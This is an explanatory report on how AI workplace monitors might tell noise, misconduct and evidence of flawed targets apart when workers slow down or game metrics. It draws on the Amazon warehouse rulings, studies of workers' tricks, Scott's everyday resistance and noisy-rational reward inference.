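# How AI monitoring systems should interpret people who game or quietly resist their metrics

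## What a monitor measures, and three ways to read a deviation

Many employers use software to record what their workers do, turn the records into scores, and pick out the people whose scores look wrong. In this report, a monitor is an AI system that does part of that job by turning records of people's work into scores, flags, recommendations or decisions. Some workers respond to monitors by slowing down, some by following every rule to the letter so that little gets done, and some by raising their scores in ways that have nothing to do with the work. The right interpretation depends on the cause, which is rarely clear from the record alone.

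A stower is a warehouse worker who puts goods on shelves and scans each item. Suppose a stower usually scans 300 items an hour, and the warehouse requires 280. This week she averages 240, a fifth below her usual rate. There are at least three ways to read the drop.

On the noise reading, the drop is random error and is not evidence about whether the warehouse has set the right target. Perhaps she had a run of bulky items, her scanner battery was failing, or she slept badly. If so, her rate should drift back towards 300 on its own, and her colleagues' rates should not have fallen at the same time except by coincidence. Mistaking a real change for noise does little harm for one week. It does more over a year, because a monitor that averages away every drop also hides the ones that have a cause, so a real breach continues or a bad target stays in place.

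Under the misbehaviour reading, the stower's rate dropped because she knowingly breached a legitimate duty, and the employer should deter such breaches. This reading doesn't fit a stower who cannot go faster, because she isn't knowingly doing anything wrong, and it may not fit one who refuses a dangerous pace, because she may have no duty to keep it. If the reading is right, her rate should depend on how likely she is to be caught, so it should be lower when no supervisor is around and higher after a warning. But a rise after a warning is weak evidence, since a frightened worker speeds up whether or not the target was sound. If the reading is wrong, the employer punishes her for bad luck or for its own mistake, and gives her a reason to hide the next bad week.

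On the evidence reading, the drop is a sign that the metric (the quantity recorded), the target (the level required) or the objective (what the monitor's builders told it to promote) is wrong. If so, we would expect everyone in the aisle to slow at about the same time, probably after a change such as heavier stock or a higher target. The results the warehouse cares about, like items ending up on the right shelf, would hold steady or even improve. If the warehouse adopts this reading wrongly, it risks loosening a good target. Workers who notice that slowing down gets targets cut then have a reason to slow down again, which harms their colleagues and customers.

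These hypotheses compete, but more than one can be true. The stower may knowingly ignore the required pace because it is injuring her shoulder, in which case she has broken a rule and also supplied information about it. The size of a drop in productivity also does little to show which hypothesis is right. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing platform, in which the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% after they were told, without explanation, that they could turn off the monitoring software. The drop seems to have depended on what people took the change to mean, because productivity did not fall when top performers were told they had earned the freedom by their impressive output. A log of their output would not show how they interpreted the change, and the drop alone would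 look like shirking.

### From scan to consequence

One of the fullest public descriptions of a working system comes from a fine. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, mostly over its handheld scanners. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) gives enough detail to follow a scan from the shelf to the supervisor:

1. A sensor or log records events. Each worker carries a scanner, and every scan leaves a record.
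2. Software computes metrics from the records. Amazon's covered quality, productivity and inactivity. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, relying on the company's own statement, puts the number of quality indicators alone at 43.
3. The software compares each metric with a target, a fixed threshold or a learned norm. Amazon used thresholds, such as an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, or a scanner silent for ten minutes or more.
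4. A value on the wrong side of the line raises a flag. Amazon's name for the too-fast scan was "stow machine gun", and for the silent scanner "idle time".
5. The flag has a consequence. Supervisors used the data to coach people or move them to other tasks, and the company used it to assess each worker every week.

A good deal of interpretation happens between the second step and the fourth. The scanner records ten minutes without a scan. "Idle" is somebody's explanation of those minutes, and it is attached to the flag before anyone has asked the worker. One of CNIL's objections was that workers might have to justify any interruption, however short.

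France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, disagreed in December 2025. It held that the indicators themselves were lawful but that keeping all of them for 31 days was not, and it cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of European rulings. The court's reasoning depended partly on each flag's purpose. The judges accepted that the 1.25-second flag existed to catch storage errors and did not impose a working speed, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A number that is acceptable as a check on errors can therefore be far more troubling as a measure of effort.

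None of those thresholds needs AI, but AI can be used at nearly every step. At the sensor, a model can turn speech or video into countable events. For example, Scientific American notes that Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. At the comparison, a model can replace the fixed threshold with a learned norm, which predicts what this worker would normally scan given the stock, the aisle and the hour. But if everyone slows down together and the system relearns its norm from recent data, the norm falls too and the system stops detecting the slowdown, whereas a fixed target would flag the whole shift.

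Software also changes what gets flagged. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), which argues for tighter regulation, lists among employers' new powers the ability to automatically flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed and combine minor ones into a case for discipline. A week at 240 that might once have passed without comment can now count, along with two late returns from break, toward a disciplinary case.

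The law has begun to require human involvement in the last step. California's Senate Bill 947, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the date the rules take effect. Corroboration matters more than the mere presence of a human, because a manager who sees only "idle time: 14 minutes" is given the system's explanation along with the number and will probably confirm it.

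### How common monitoring is

*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD paper based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, reports that 90% of US firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include shift-scheduling software and tools that contain no AI. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had tools that penalize poor performance.

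Workers in Europe report much less monitoring. In an EU survey from 2024 and 2025, 37% said a system monitored their working hours automatically and 24% said an algorithm set their schedules, according to *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) by the JRC, the European Commission's research service. Eurofound's *A new world of work* is closer to the present question. It found that 17% of workers said a computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent. These results are compatible with the OECD's because a manager answers for the whole firm, while a worker answers only for herself and may not know what software is running. In the United States, where firms use more of these tools, Equitable Growth (2024) found that most workers report some form of electronic monitoring.

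All of these surveys predate 2026, and none of their figures separates AI from ordinary software. The evidence for 2026 is mostly reporting and testimony. In August the Associated Press wrote of "thousands of employers" tracking workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications, in a story ABC News ran as *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). In October the Berkeley Labor Center published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report by a coalition of research and labour organisations. According to *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report names dozens of monitoring platforms and draws on the experience of 25 workers in fields from warehousing and healthcare to software engineering. Accounts from 25 people can show what kinds of monitoring exist and how workers experience them, but not how common they are, and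 some of the report's publishers campaign on the issue.

### Metric, target, objective, principal

The stower's case illustrates four terms that need to be kept distinct. The metric is items scanned per hour, and the target is 280. The objective might be "maximise items scanned per paid hour, less a penalty for errors". The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the monitor acts, here the company that runs the warehouse.

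An objective can differ from what the principal wants. The company presumably wants goods stored where pickers can find them, at a reasonable cost, by people who will still be fit to work next year, but the objective covers only part of this. The metric and the target can also be flawed. The metric may give no credit for untangling a badly packed pallet, and someone may have set the target in a season of small, light items. If the objective leaves out injuries, even a perfect metric and a carefully chosen target would steer people the wrong way.

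Lannie Duong, a pharmacist interviewed by the Associated Press, describes something similar in a clinic. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and questioned in her evaluations why she took so long. Her patients had chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, and she often worked through interpreters. Minutes per appointment accurately measures how long a pharmacist takes, but it may not be a good measure of her work, and by Duong's account her employer didn't address that question in the evaluations.

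Even a metric that starts out good may not stay good. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated what is now called Goodhart's law, that observed statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. He drew it from British monetary policy, where officials had relied on an apparently stable relationship between interest rates and the money supply. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s when they tried to use it to guide policy. The law's popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

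In the warehouse, before anyone sets a target, scans and stored goods rise and fall together because workers scan items as they store them. Once workers get warnings for falling below 280 scans an hour, they have a reason to raise their scans any way they can, including by picking out the small items first or shelving carelessly. Scans then go up, but the number of properly stored goods does not.

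A metric can improve while the goal behind it suffers, even if nobody cheats. Scientific American cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers became less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. The limit is meant to keep drivers safe, but they may have hurried to finish within the permitted time. The same article reports a 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, covering more than 23,000 people, which found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance. Ravid attributes this partly to workarounds. Still, Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and it does not imply that every target fails or that every missed target is a bad one.

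### Working back from behaviour to aims

Behaviour that can spoil a measure can also be evidence of what people are trying to achieve. Reward inference tries to use it that way, most famously in inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Because an observer can see only the person's choices, the method starts with a range of candidate reward functions, calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each, and gives more weight to the candidates that make them more probable. In symbols, P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R), where R is a candidate reward function, P(R) is how plausible it seemed beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

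The last term is difficult because calculating how probable a choice is under a given reward function requires a model of how people choose. Usually the model assumes that they pick better options more often, but not always. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the effect of a wrong model with the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They first used a model in which Alice chooses rationally apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, this model gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the probability only returned to about where it had started, because the whole sequence was now attributed to noise. A second model allowed that Alice might give extra weight to costs that fall today, as procrastinators do, and it never gave a high probability that she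 didn't care.

A modeller could make the same errors about the stower's week. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly thinks an action was possible may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to take it. If the stower's shoulder keeps her from reaching 300, a modeller who assumes she could reach it would conclude that she likes working slowly, and would mistake her drop for misbehaviour. A modeller who leaves out the right explanation in a different way would dismiss the drop as noise, like Alice's nine days. The evidence reading can also be wrong, because a modeller who assumes that workers slow down only for good reasons will attribute every slow week to a flawed target.

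## How slowdowns, work to rule, gaming and fraud differ

A stower whose rate drops from 300 scans an hour to 240 may be deliberately working slowly, following every rule in the manual or struggling with a faulty scanner. A steady rate of 300 may also be the result of either hard work or cheating.

In a slowdown, workers deliberately work below the pace they could sustain. An older word for this is soldiering. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) lists it among workers' responses to surveillance, based on 200 Reddit posts and interviews with ten people.

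Work to rule means following every written rule exactly and doing nothing more, so that output falls. The worker is still working, and may be busier than usual.

Gaming means raising a metric without a matching gain in what it is meant to measure. Sum and colleagues cite older research in which call-centre workers left the line open after hanging up, or pretended to be talking. This definition of gaming is based only on results, whereas a causal one would also include how the worker's choice affected the metric.

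Here, fraud means knowingly creating a false record to get pay or another benefit one isn't owed. Legal definitions are more detailed and differ between countries. A worker can game a metric with records that are all true. For example, a stower who picks out the small items first still shelves everything she scans.

An honest error is a wrong record or result that nobody intended, and the worker may not have caused it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports that scanners in Amazon's American warehouses sometimes logged workers out mid-task, and stalled conveyors counted against workers' scores.

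Five questions help to separate these acts.

| Act | Does it break a rule? | Does output change, or only the metric? | Is it hidden? | Do workers share it? | Who gains or loses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Often only a target | Both fall | The pace is visible, the intent usually isn't | Sometimes | Workers save effort; the employer loses output |
| Work to rule | No written rule, though it may breach the contract | Output falls; scores for compliance may rise | Often not | Usually | Workers gain leverage; the employer and customers lose |
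| Gaming | Sometimes | The metric rises by more than output | Usually | Often, as tips | The worker gains a better score; the employer loses accurate information |
| Fraud | Yes | The record is false, and output may fall | Yes | Sometimes | The worker gains something unearned, at the employer's expense |
| Honest error | Only by accident | Either can change | No | Only when there is a common cause, such as a broken conveyor | Nobody gains by design |

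The question about output best distinguishes these acts, but a monitor can't answer it from the metric alone. Somebody has to check the shelves to know whether 300 scans mean 300 well-stored items.

Gaming a metric can also hurt coworkers, not just the employer. One Reddit user quoted by Sum and colleagues describes jobs in which employers compare each worker with the average and discipline the slow ones. The user says people sacrifice quality and safety to improve their times, which makes the average faster, and everyone then has to compete with it. In such a workplace, a trick that improves one person's number makes the job harder for colleagues who don't use it.

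### Why resistance can look like laziness

The best-known account of disguised resistance is *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), which the political scientist James Scott based on his fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-farming village from 1978 to 1980. Scott uses the term "everyday resistance" for small, undeclared acts by which people with little power push back, such as dragging their feet, feigning ignorance, pretending to comply or pilfering.

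The women who transplanted the village's rice seedlings are a good example. Scott recounts in *Everyday forms of peasant resistance* that workers cut almost all of the region's rice by hand in 1975, but combine harvesters brought in about 80% of it by 1980. Wages from rice work fell by nearly half. But the machines could not transplant seedlings, so the women still had some bargaining power, and in 1977 three of the village's five transplanting groups tried to boycott the farmers who had hired combines.

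The women never refused anyone outright. They told the farmers who had used the machines that they were busy and couldn't get to their land yet. This was plausible, because there were only a dozen or so of these farmers and plenty of other fields to plant. After more than two weeks, six of the larger farmers let it be known that they were arranging for outside labourers. The women hastily sent word that they would start within days.

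A planting log would have shown that some fields were planted late and that the workers were busy. The women had never declared a boycott, so they could deny there had been one and go back to work for the same farmers.

They had good reasons for caution. When people demonstrated in the state capital in 1980 for a higher rice price, the authorities arrested many opposition figures. Poor villagers also depended on the people they resented. One man, Hassan, whose wealthy employer had paid him less than he expected, said nothing because "when I'm sick or need work, I may have to ask him again." Apart from the combines, the changes that hurt the poor had mostly affected a few families at a time, so the poor rarely all had the same grievance at once.

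Disguise also helps people avoid an open confrontation. In a later essay, *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott compares two groups of tenants who are equally far behind with the rent. If the first group also declares that the land is theirs by right, the landlord will probably respond quickly and with force. The second group can pay later without anyone having to back down in public. Laziness, stupidity and error make good cover for the same reason. Landlords and managers already half expect these faults, and they challenge nobody's authority.

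If this is right, workers deliberately make some of their resistance look like noise. The owner of a monitoring system also can't take a lack of complaints as acceptance of a target, since the workers with the most reason to object may face the greatest risk if they do.

Everyday resistance can include gaming as well as slowness. In the same village, the state collected an Islamic tithe, a tenth of the harvest, in rice. Some farmers handed over grain that was damp or mixed with straw and stones, so its weight overstated the amount of usable rice. Others under-reported their land or never registered it. Deliveries averaged less than a fifth of what the law required, yet nobody protested publicly. None of the official tithe had ever come back to the village's poor, but most villagers still gave voluntary tithes to poor relatives, neighbours and harvest workers. Scott takes this as evidence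 that villagers objected less to parting with rice than to how officials collected and distributed it.

The account is easy to overuse, because someone looking for resistance could see it in any idle hour. Scott concedes that intent is hard to prove when people have strong reasons to conceal it. He is willing to infer it when the acts form an established pattern, a shared culture treats them as just, and the balance of power rules out most other ways of objecting. A monitoring system usually has data on the pattern at most. On Scott's reading, historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese would call much of this behaviour a trivial way of coping. Powerful people use the same methods too. Landowners facing land reform, for example, have put their holdings in other people's names and bribed officials.

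Everyday resistance usually takes some cooperation, even when nobody organises it. A slave who shirked depended on other slaves to keep quiet, and a poacher depended on his neighbours. So a worker who resists alone may still have colleagues who know about it.

### What work to rule shows about rules

Workers don't need to disguise work to rule, because they are doing what their employer told them to do. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott treats it as the clearest proof that a formal plan always leaves out something essential. Every production process depends on informal practices and improvisations that nobody could fully write down, so workers can nearly halt production just by following the rules meticulously.

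The economist David Henderson quotes an account of a long work-to-rule strike at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery. Workers had devised quicker methods than those the company's engineers had specified. During the dispute they went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality. The same passage describes Paris, where traffic moves only because drivers sensibly ignore many of the regulations, and strict obedience can bring it to a standstill.

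A monitor could badly misread a work-to-rule dispute. If it scores compliance with procedure, it will give its highest scores in the week when output is lowest. If it scores output, it will flag people who have broken no written rule. The drop in output roughly indicates how much unwritten effort the employer normally receives, such as a stower untangling a badly packed pallet. It probably overstates that effort, because people working to rule tend to choose the slowest reasonable interpretation of each rule.

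This doesn't mean employers should do without rules. Scott says he opposes planning that leaves no room for local knowledge, not planning in general. An incomplete manual can still be useful, provided nobody mistakes it for a full description of the job.

### Which resistance a monitor can recognise

Scholars disagree about whether behaviour like the transplanters' counts as resistance. In *Conceptualizing Resistance*, Hollander and Einwohner (2004) reviewed the competing definitions and found that they differ mainly on whether the person must intend to resist and whether other people must recognise the act as resistance. They used these two questions to build a typology of resistance.

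A monitor can face four cases, depending on whether behaviour is intended as resistance and whether it is recognised as such. Some resistance is both intended and recognised, like an announced work to rule. Some is intended but goes unrecognised, as the transplanters' delays would have been if the farmers had believed the excuse. Sometimes a manager or a monitor mistakes other behaviour for resistance, as when a stower with an injured shoulder gets a warning for slacking. Other behaviour is neither intended nor taken as resistance, including most of a worker's ordinary bad weeks.

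Only the first case is easy for a monitor to identify, and only because the resistance is announced. The output data would look much the same without the announcement. Intended but unrecognised resistance leaves traces in the data, but they are designed to resemble those of honest error. A monitor can't detect the third case by itself, because it can't distinguish a mistaken accusation from a correct one. This happened to one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees when Amazon's system recorded an hour of work as a break and a manager asked for an explanation. The worker credited the good outcome to a decent relationship with management, and said that the same error could cause problems for other people.

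Recognition also depends on who is looking. A colleague at the next station may understand at once why somebody scans ten books in a row, while the software records only that the person is stowing unusually fast.

### When the game serves the employer

Some games workers play with their targets benefit the employer. The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a factory job and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The factory paid a bonus for output above a quota, and his fellow workers improvised tools and sped up their machines to beat it, which they called "making out". Cheon and Erickson, who build on his analysis, quote his admission that he was soon "spontaneously cooperating with management in the production of greater surplus value". Surplus value is the Marxist term for the value workers produce beyond their wages.

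Burawoy thought that neither coercion nor the extra money could explain how hard he worked. In his view, playing the game led workers to consent to its rules. Winning made a tedious job bearable, and while workers were absorbed in beating a quota, they weren't disputing whether it was fair.

Making out is not gaming in the sense defined above, because output rises along with the metric. Workers who hit a target with enthusiasm may be enjoying the challenge, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that the target is reasonable or safe. Such games do not always favour the employer. In a machine shop that Donald Roy studied in the 1940s, workers deliberately held their output down.

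Cheon and Erickson argue that most of the tricks they heard about at Amazon are closer to making out. The tricks keep productivity rates high, so they largely suit management, and the company is unlikely to stamp them out. That follows only if a higher rate means more work gets done, and whether it does varies from trick to trick.

### Five tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Cheon spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, mostly through three of their online communities, and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. Workers said they were measured by their "rate", the number of items they handled per hour. In the online discussions, new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, reported a standard of just over 200 an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. One interviewee said reaching 99.6% of the required rate could still count as underperforming. The system also recorded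 "time off task" when scans stopped for a few minutes, and by one worker's account, more than two hours of it led to instant dismissal.

The study includes no observations from the warehouse floor or measurements of output, so it shows how workers say the tricks work, but not how common they are or how much they reduce output. Cheon and Erickson also expect that people kept some tricks to themselves. They don't check each trick against Amazon's written rules, so the answers about rules below are inferences.

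| Trick | Does it break a rule? | Does output change, or only the metric? | Is it hidden? | Do workers share it? | Who gains or loses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning printed barcodes at one spot | Probably, since a shelf scan is supposed to show where the picker is | Depends on whether it saves walking | Yes | No help needed | The picker's rate rises; the warehouse loses a check on location |
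| Scanning identical books in a batch | It departs from the expected sequence | Probably both | From the software, not from people nearby | The technique is, the act isn't | The stower saves effort; a miscount would hurt later pickers |
| Logging out to get a better route | Unclear | One picker's rate rises; total output probably dips | Yes | Widely known, done alone | The picker gains; a colleague gets the bad route |
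| A friend scanning for an absent worker | Probably | One real item reaches a shelf, but the absence disappears | Yes | Takes two people | The absent worker gains; the friend and the employer lose a little time |
| Faking GPS to clock in | Yes | Recorded hours exceed hours worked | Yes | Done alone | The worker gains unearned pay, at the employer's expense |

The books are the clearest example of a trick that may save real effort. A stower with ten copies of the same book is supposed to scan each copy, scan the shelf and put the book away before moving to the next. The interviewee instead scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelves all ten books in one pile. Suppose each pair of scans takes two seconds and shelving one book takes four. The official method then takes 60 seconds for ten books. If he can shelve the pile in ten seconds, his method takes 30, a real saving of half the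 time.

He describes the trick, however, as a way "to make it look like we're stowing really fast". It could also do that if the software measured only the gaps between scans and ignored the longer pause at the end, because it would then record two seconds a book instead of the true three. He also has to count correctly. If he scans ten books and shelves nine, the stock record is wrong and a picker will later search for a book that isn't there. A quick enough batch would also set off a flag like the French warehouses' "stow machine gun", even if he had counted correctly.

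The printed barcodes are harder to judge. A picker normally walks to a shelf, scans its barcode and then scans the item. One interviewee had a cart with a printer, so she printed both barcodes and scanned them without going to the shelf, which pushed her rate "really high". She said that pickers without the trick have to keep making the same trips back and forth on the computer's instructions. If she collected several items in one trip and scanned the barcodes separately, she walked less, and the trick is evidence that the software's routes are inefficient. If she walked just as far at another time, the trick raised only her recorded rate. Her account doesn't make clear which she did. In both cases, the location scan no longer confirms that anybody was at the shelf.

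A picker who is assigned a route with widely scattered items can log out of the scanner and wait about five minutes while the system gives the route to someone else. When he logs back in, he will probably get a better one. This saves no work overall, because a colleague still has to walk the bad route, and the warehouse loses up to five minutes of the picker's time. A monitor that compares individuals would nevertheless rate the picker who dodged the route above the colleague who walked it. The worker who explained this trick had heard of others using it.

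The friend's scan is on the border between gaming and fraud. A stower who needs to leave asks a neighbour to come over in two or three minutes and stow one item with the absent stower's scanner, which takes about 30 seconds. The neighbour shelves a real item, so the stock record is correct, but the record of who did the work and whether the stower was there is false. If the stower left to get out of work, he was paid for minutes he didn't earn. If he went to the bathroom, he may have hidden an absence that no reasonable employer would penalise, which suggests a problem with the few-minute threshold more than with him.

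Faking a GPS location to clock in is fraud by almost any definition. During the pandemic Amazon let workers clock in by phone, using their location, and one interviewee knew of people who used a fake-GPS app so that they could arrive late or leave early. Their recorded hours, which directly determine pay, were false. The motive could still be informative, for example if shifts clashed with the only available bus, but it would not make the record true.

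Cheon and Erickson sort the tricks differently, by how far workers go along with the system. They class printed barcodes as "active consenting-resistance", because the worker accepts the goal of a high rate but deceives the software that measures it. "Passive" consenting resistance means breaking rules unnoticed, as when workers with no chairs at their stations sit on cases of water. Faking GPS is "non-consenting", because the worker refuses to go along with the system. These categories help explain motives, but they don't show whether a trick does harm, since a worker can accept the goal of a high rate and still leave a colleague with the worst route in the building.

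Workers mostly used the tricks on their own, and the study found little sign of organised action. They seldom had time to talk on the job and learned a good deal from one another online. Online sharing can spread a technique across many warehouses without anyone coordinating it, so a monitor could find the same odd scanning pattern in several states and wrongly infer a conspiracy.

Managers altered the numbers too. They could edit workers' time records, ostensibly to correct errors, and one interviewee said they often did so to "hide hours" that would have lowered the managers' own figures for output per hour. If so, the managers responsible for checking workers' records made some of the false entries in them.

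## Reading resistance as noise

Work records can be misleading even when no one has altered them. Amazon's scanners sometimes logged workers out mid-task. Conveyors stall, and even a good stower sometimes gets a pallet of awkward boxes. In these cases it is right to treat the irregularity as noise, and a manager who looks for a motive may wrongly infer one.

Ordinary variation alone can cause many missed targets. Suppose a stower's weekly average varies around 300 scans an hour with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 30. If the variation follows a bell curve, she will fall below the target of 280 in about a quarter of all weeks without changing how she works. In a warehouse with 1,000 such stowers, about 23 will average 240 or less in any given week. If a manager warns those 23, nearly all of them will improve the following week because such a low average is unlikely to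 occur twice in a row, and the manager may wrongly credit the warning.

### The noisy-rational model

If researchers who infer people's goals assumed that people always choose perfectly, a single slip would rule out the true explanation. Their usual way to allow for mistakes is the noisy-rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is how good the action is for the person, exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) is how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick any action, and when it is very large, they pick the best one almost every time.

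Suppose a fast shift is worth 3 to the stower and a slow one is worth 1. The probability of a slow shift is then 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is 12% if β is 1 and about 2% if β is 2.

In this model, people make a mistake less often the more they lose by it. If a bonus raises the value of a fast shift from 3 to 5, the share of slow shifts at β = 1 should fall from 12% to 2%. If a stower has as many slow shifts after the bonus as before, they probably aren't mistakes of this kind. A bonus also wouldn't reduce slow shifts caused by a failing scanner battery, because those aren't errors in choosing, which are all the model describes. A monitor that uses β to account for both choice errors and equipment failures will underestimate how carefully people choose.

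Someone also has to choose β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that earlier work often set it to 1 or used a rule of thumb. β can also be derived from an assumed error rate. For example, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) converts an error rate of between 0.1% and 5% into a β of roughly 3 to 7, for values that run from 0 to 1.

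Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β from a calibration phase in which they already knew what goal people were pursuing. This improved the inferences even when simulated people had systematic biases, such as caring too much about immediate rewards, which no β above zero describes exactly. A warehouse could similarly run a trial in which speed is the only goal. But a stower may be able to work for an hour at a pace that would injure her within a month, so the trial could make her ordinary shifts look careless.

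They also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the stower really values a fast shift at 3 and a slow one at 1, the probability of a single slow shift is 12% at β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 at β = 5. An observer who assumes β = 5 would therefore almost rule out the true values after one slow shift.

A low β is therefore the more cautious assumption for someone who can collect more evidence. Its drawback in the workplace is that, as β approaches 0, every possible objective explains the workers' behaviour equally well, so nothing they do can count as evidence against the target.

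### Seventy slow shifts

Suppose a monitor's builders have fixed the values at 3 for a fast shift and 1 for a slow one, and the records show 70 slow shifts out of 100. The probability of a slow shift is 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which cannot exceed 50% for any β of zero or more. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which means the worker acts at random. That description fits her record poorly, because she works slowly more than twice as often as she works fast.

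The builders may have left out a drawback of the fast pace, such as pain in her shoulder. If this drawback lowers the value of a fast shift from 3 to 3 − c, the probability of a slow shift becomes 1/(1 + exp(β(2 − c))), which is 70% when β(2 − c) is about −0.85. If β is 1, for example, c is about 2.85. A fast shift is then worth about 0.15 to her and a slow one is worth 1, so she is choosing the better option most of the time.

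We can compare the two explanations by multiplying the probabilities each gives to the 100 shifts. Random choice gives 0.5¹⁰⁰, while the hidden cost gives 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰, which is about 3,700 times larger. Part of this advantage arises because the hidden-cost model can adjust its cost to match almost any share of slow shifts. One way to correct for that is to treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before seeing the data. The hidden-cost model's probability is then about 430 times larger than that of random choice, which is still strong evidence against random choice.

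The data determine only the product β(2 − c), not the cost c itself. A β of 0.5 with a cost of 3.7 fits as well as a β of 1 with a cost of 2.85, so a careless worker with a large hidden cost looks the same as a careful worker with a smaller one. This is a simple case of a general result that behaviour alone is not enough to separate preferences from irrationality.

The calculation also doesn't show why the shifts were slow. Shoulder pain, heavy stock, anger at a manager and a wish to chat with colleagues would all fit equally well. Some of these would suggest that the target is wrong, and others that the worker is shirking. The 70 slow shifts are good evidence against treating the slowness as noise, but they don't favour either of these explanations.

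### Why a coordinated slowdown doesn't average out

Multiplying the probabilities of 100 shifts is valid only if the shifts are independent given the model, meaning that once you know the model, the outcome of one shift doesn't help predict another. The case for ignoring noise usually depends on the same assumption. If an aisle has 25 stowers whose weekly rates each have a standard deviation of 30, and their good and bad weeks are independent, the variations mostly cancel out and the aisle's average has a standard deviation of only 6.

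Variation from shared causes doesn't cancel out in an average. If half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from things that affect all stowers alike, such as the stock or the conveyor, the standard deviation of the aisle's average is about 22, and adding more stowers hardly reduces it. If a coordinated slowdown cuts everyone's rate by 60 scans an hour, the average also drops by 60.

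A monitor that compares each stower only with her own past could miss this. A drop of 60 is two standard deviations for one stower, which is unusual but happens by chance, so the monitor might dismiss 25 separate drops as bad luck. For the aisle as a whole, the same drop is ten standard deviations under the independence assumption, which is too large for chance to be a serious explanation.

The assumption can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 100 shifts came from ten stowers over ten days, and all ten were slow on the same seven days. The records are then closer to ten independent observations than to 100, and the factor of 3,700 in favour of a hidden cost shrinks to about 2.3, which is very weak evidence.

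The pattern of slow days, however, is very strong evidence of a common cause. If each stower's pace were a coin toss, all ten would match on a given day with a probability of 1 in 512, but they matched ten days in a row. The cause might still be innocent. A conveyor that stalled on seven days would produce the same records as an agreement among the stowers, so a manager should check the maintenance log before looking for organisers.

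### Using β as a warning

The β of zero in the 70-shift example could be read as a conclusion about the worker or as a sign that the builders left something out. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) developed the second reading for robots that learn from people's physical corrections.

Such a robot has a list of features a person might care about, like how high it carries a cup above the table. Earlier methods found the combination of features that best explained a person's push, on the assumption that at least one combination could explain it. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β as well. If the person wants something on the list, at least one combination should make her push look sensible, giving a high β. If her push looks random under every combination, β stays low, and there is a good chance that the list is missing something she cares about.

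To estimate β from a push, the robot compares it with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

‖u‖ is the size of the actual push, ‖u\*‖ is the size of the gentlest equivalent push, and k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Suppose the robot's model includes only the cup's height, and a person shoves the arm sideways to keep it away from her body. If the cup also drops a little, the robot could infer that she wanted it lower. But a light downward push would have lowered it with much less effort, so the estimated β is low, which is a reason to doubt that inference.

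Researchers tested the idea by asking twelve people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup, correcting the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The arm did not learn at this stage. Afterwards, the researchers reran the calculation with different features removed from the robot's list, so that the same push could count as correcting a feature the robot knew about or one it didn't. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017). The 521 reflects repeated estimates from the same twelve people, so it is weak evidence of how widely the result would generalise.

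The researchers then ran a user study with 12 participants to see whether estimating β improved learning. Each participant corrected the arm in four tasks, using both the new method and one that kept β fixed. The robot's model included the feature being corrected in only two of the tasks. They measured regret, which here means the difference in features between the arm's resulting movement and the intended one.

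| Comparison of estimated β with fixed β | Result |
|---|---|
| Regret over all tasks | Lower with estimated β (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058) |
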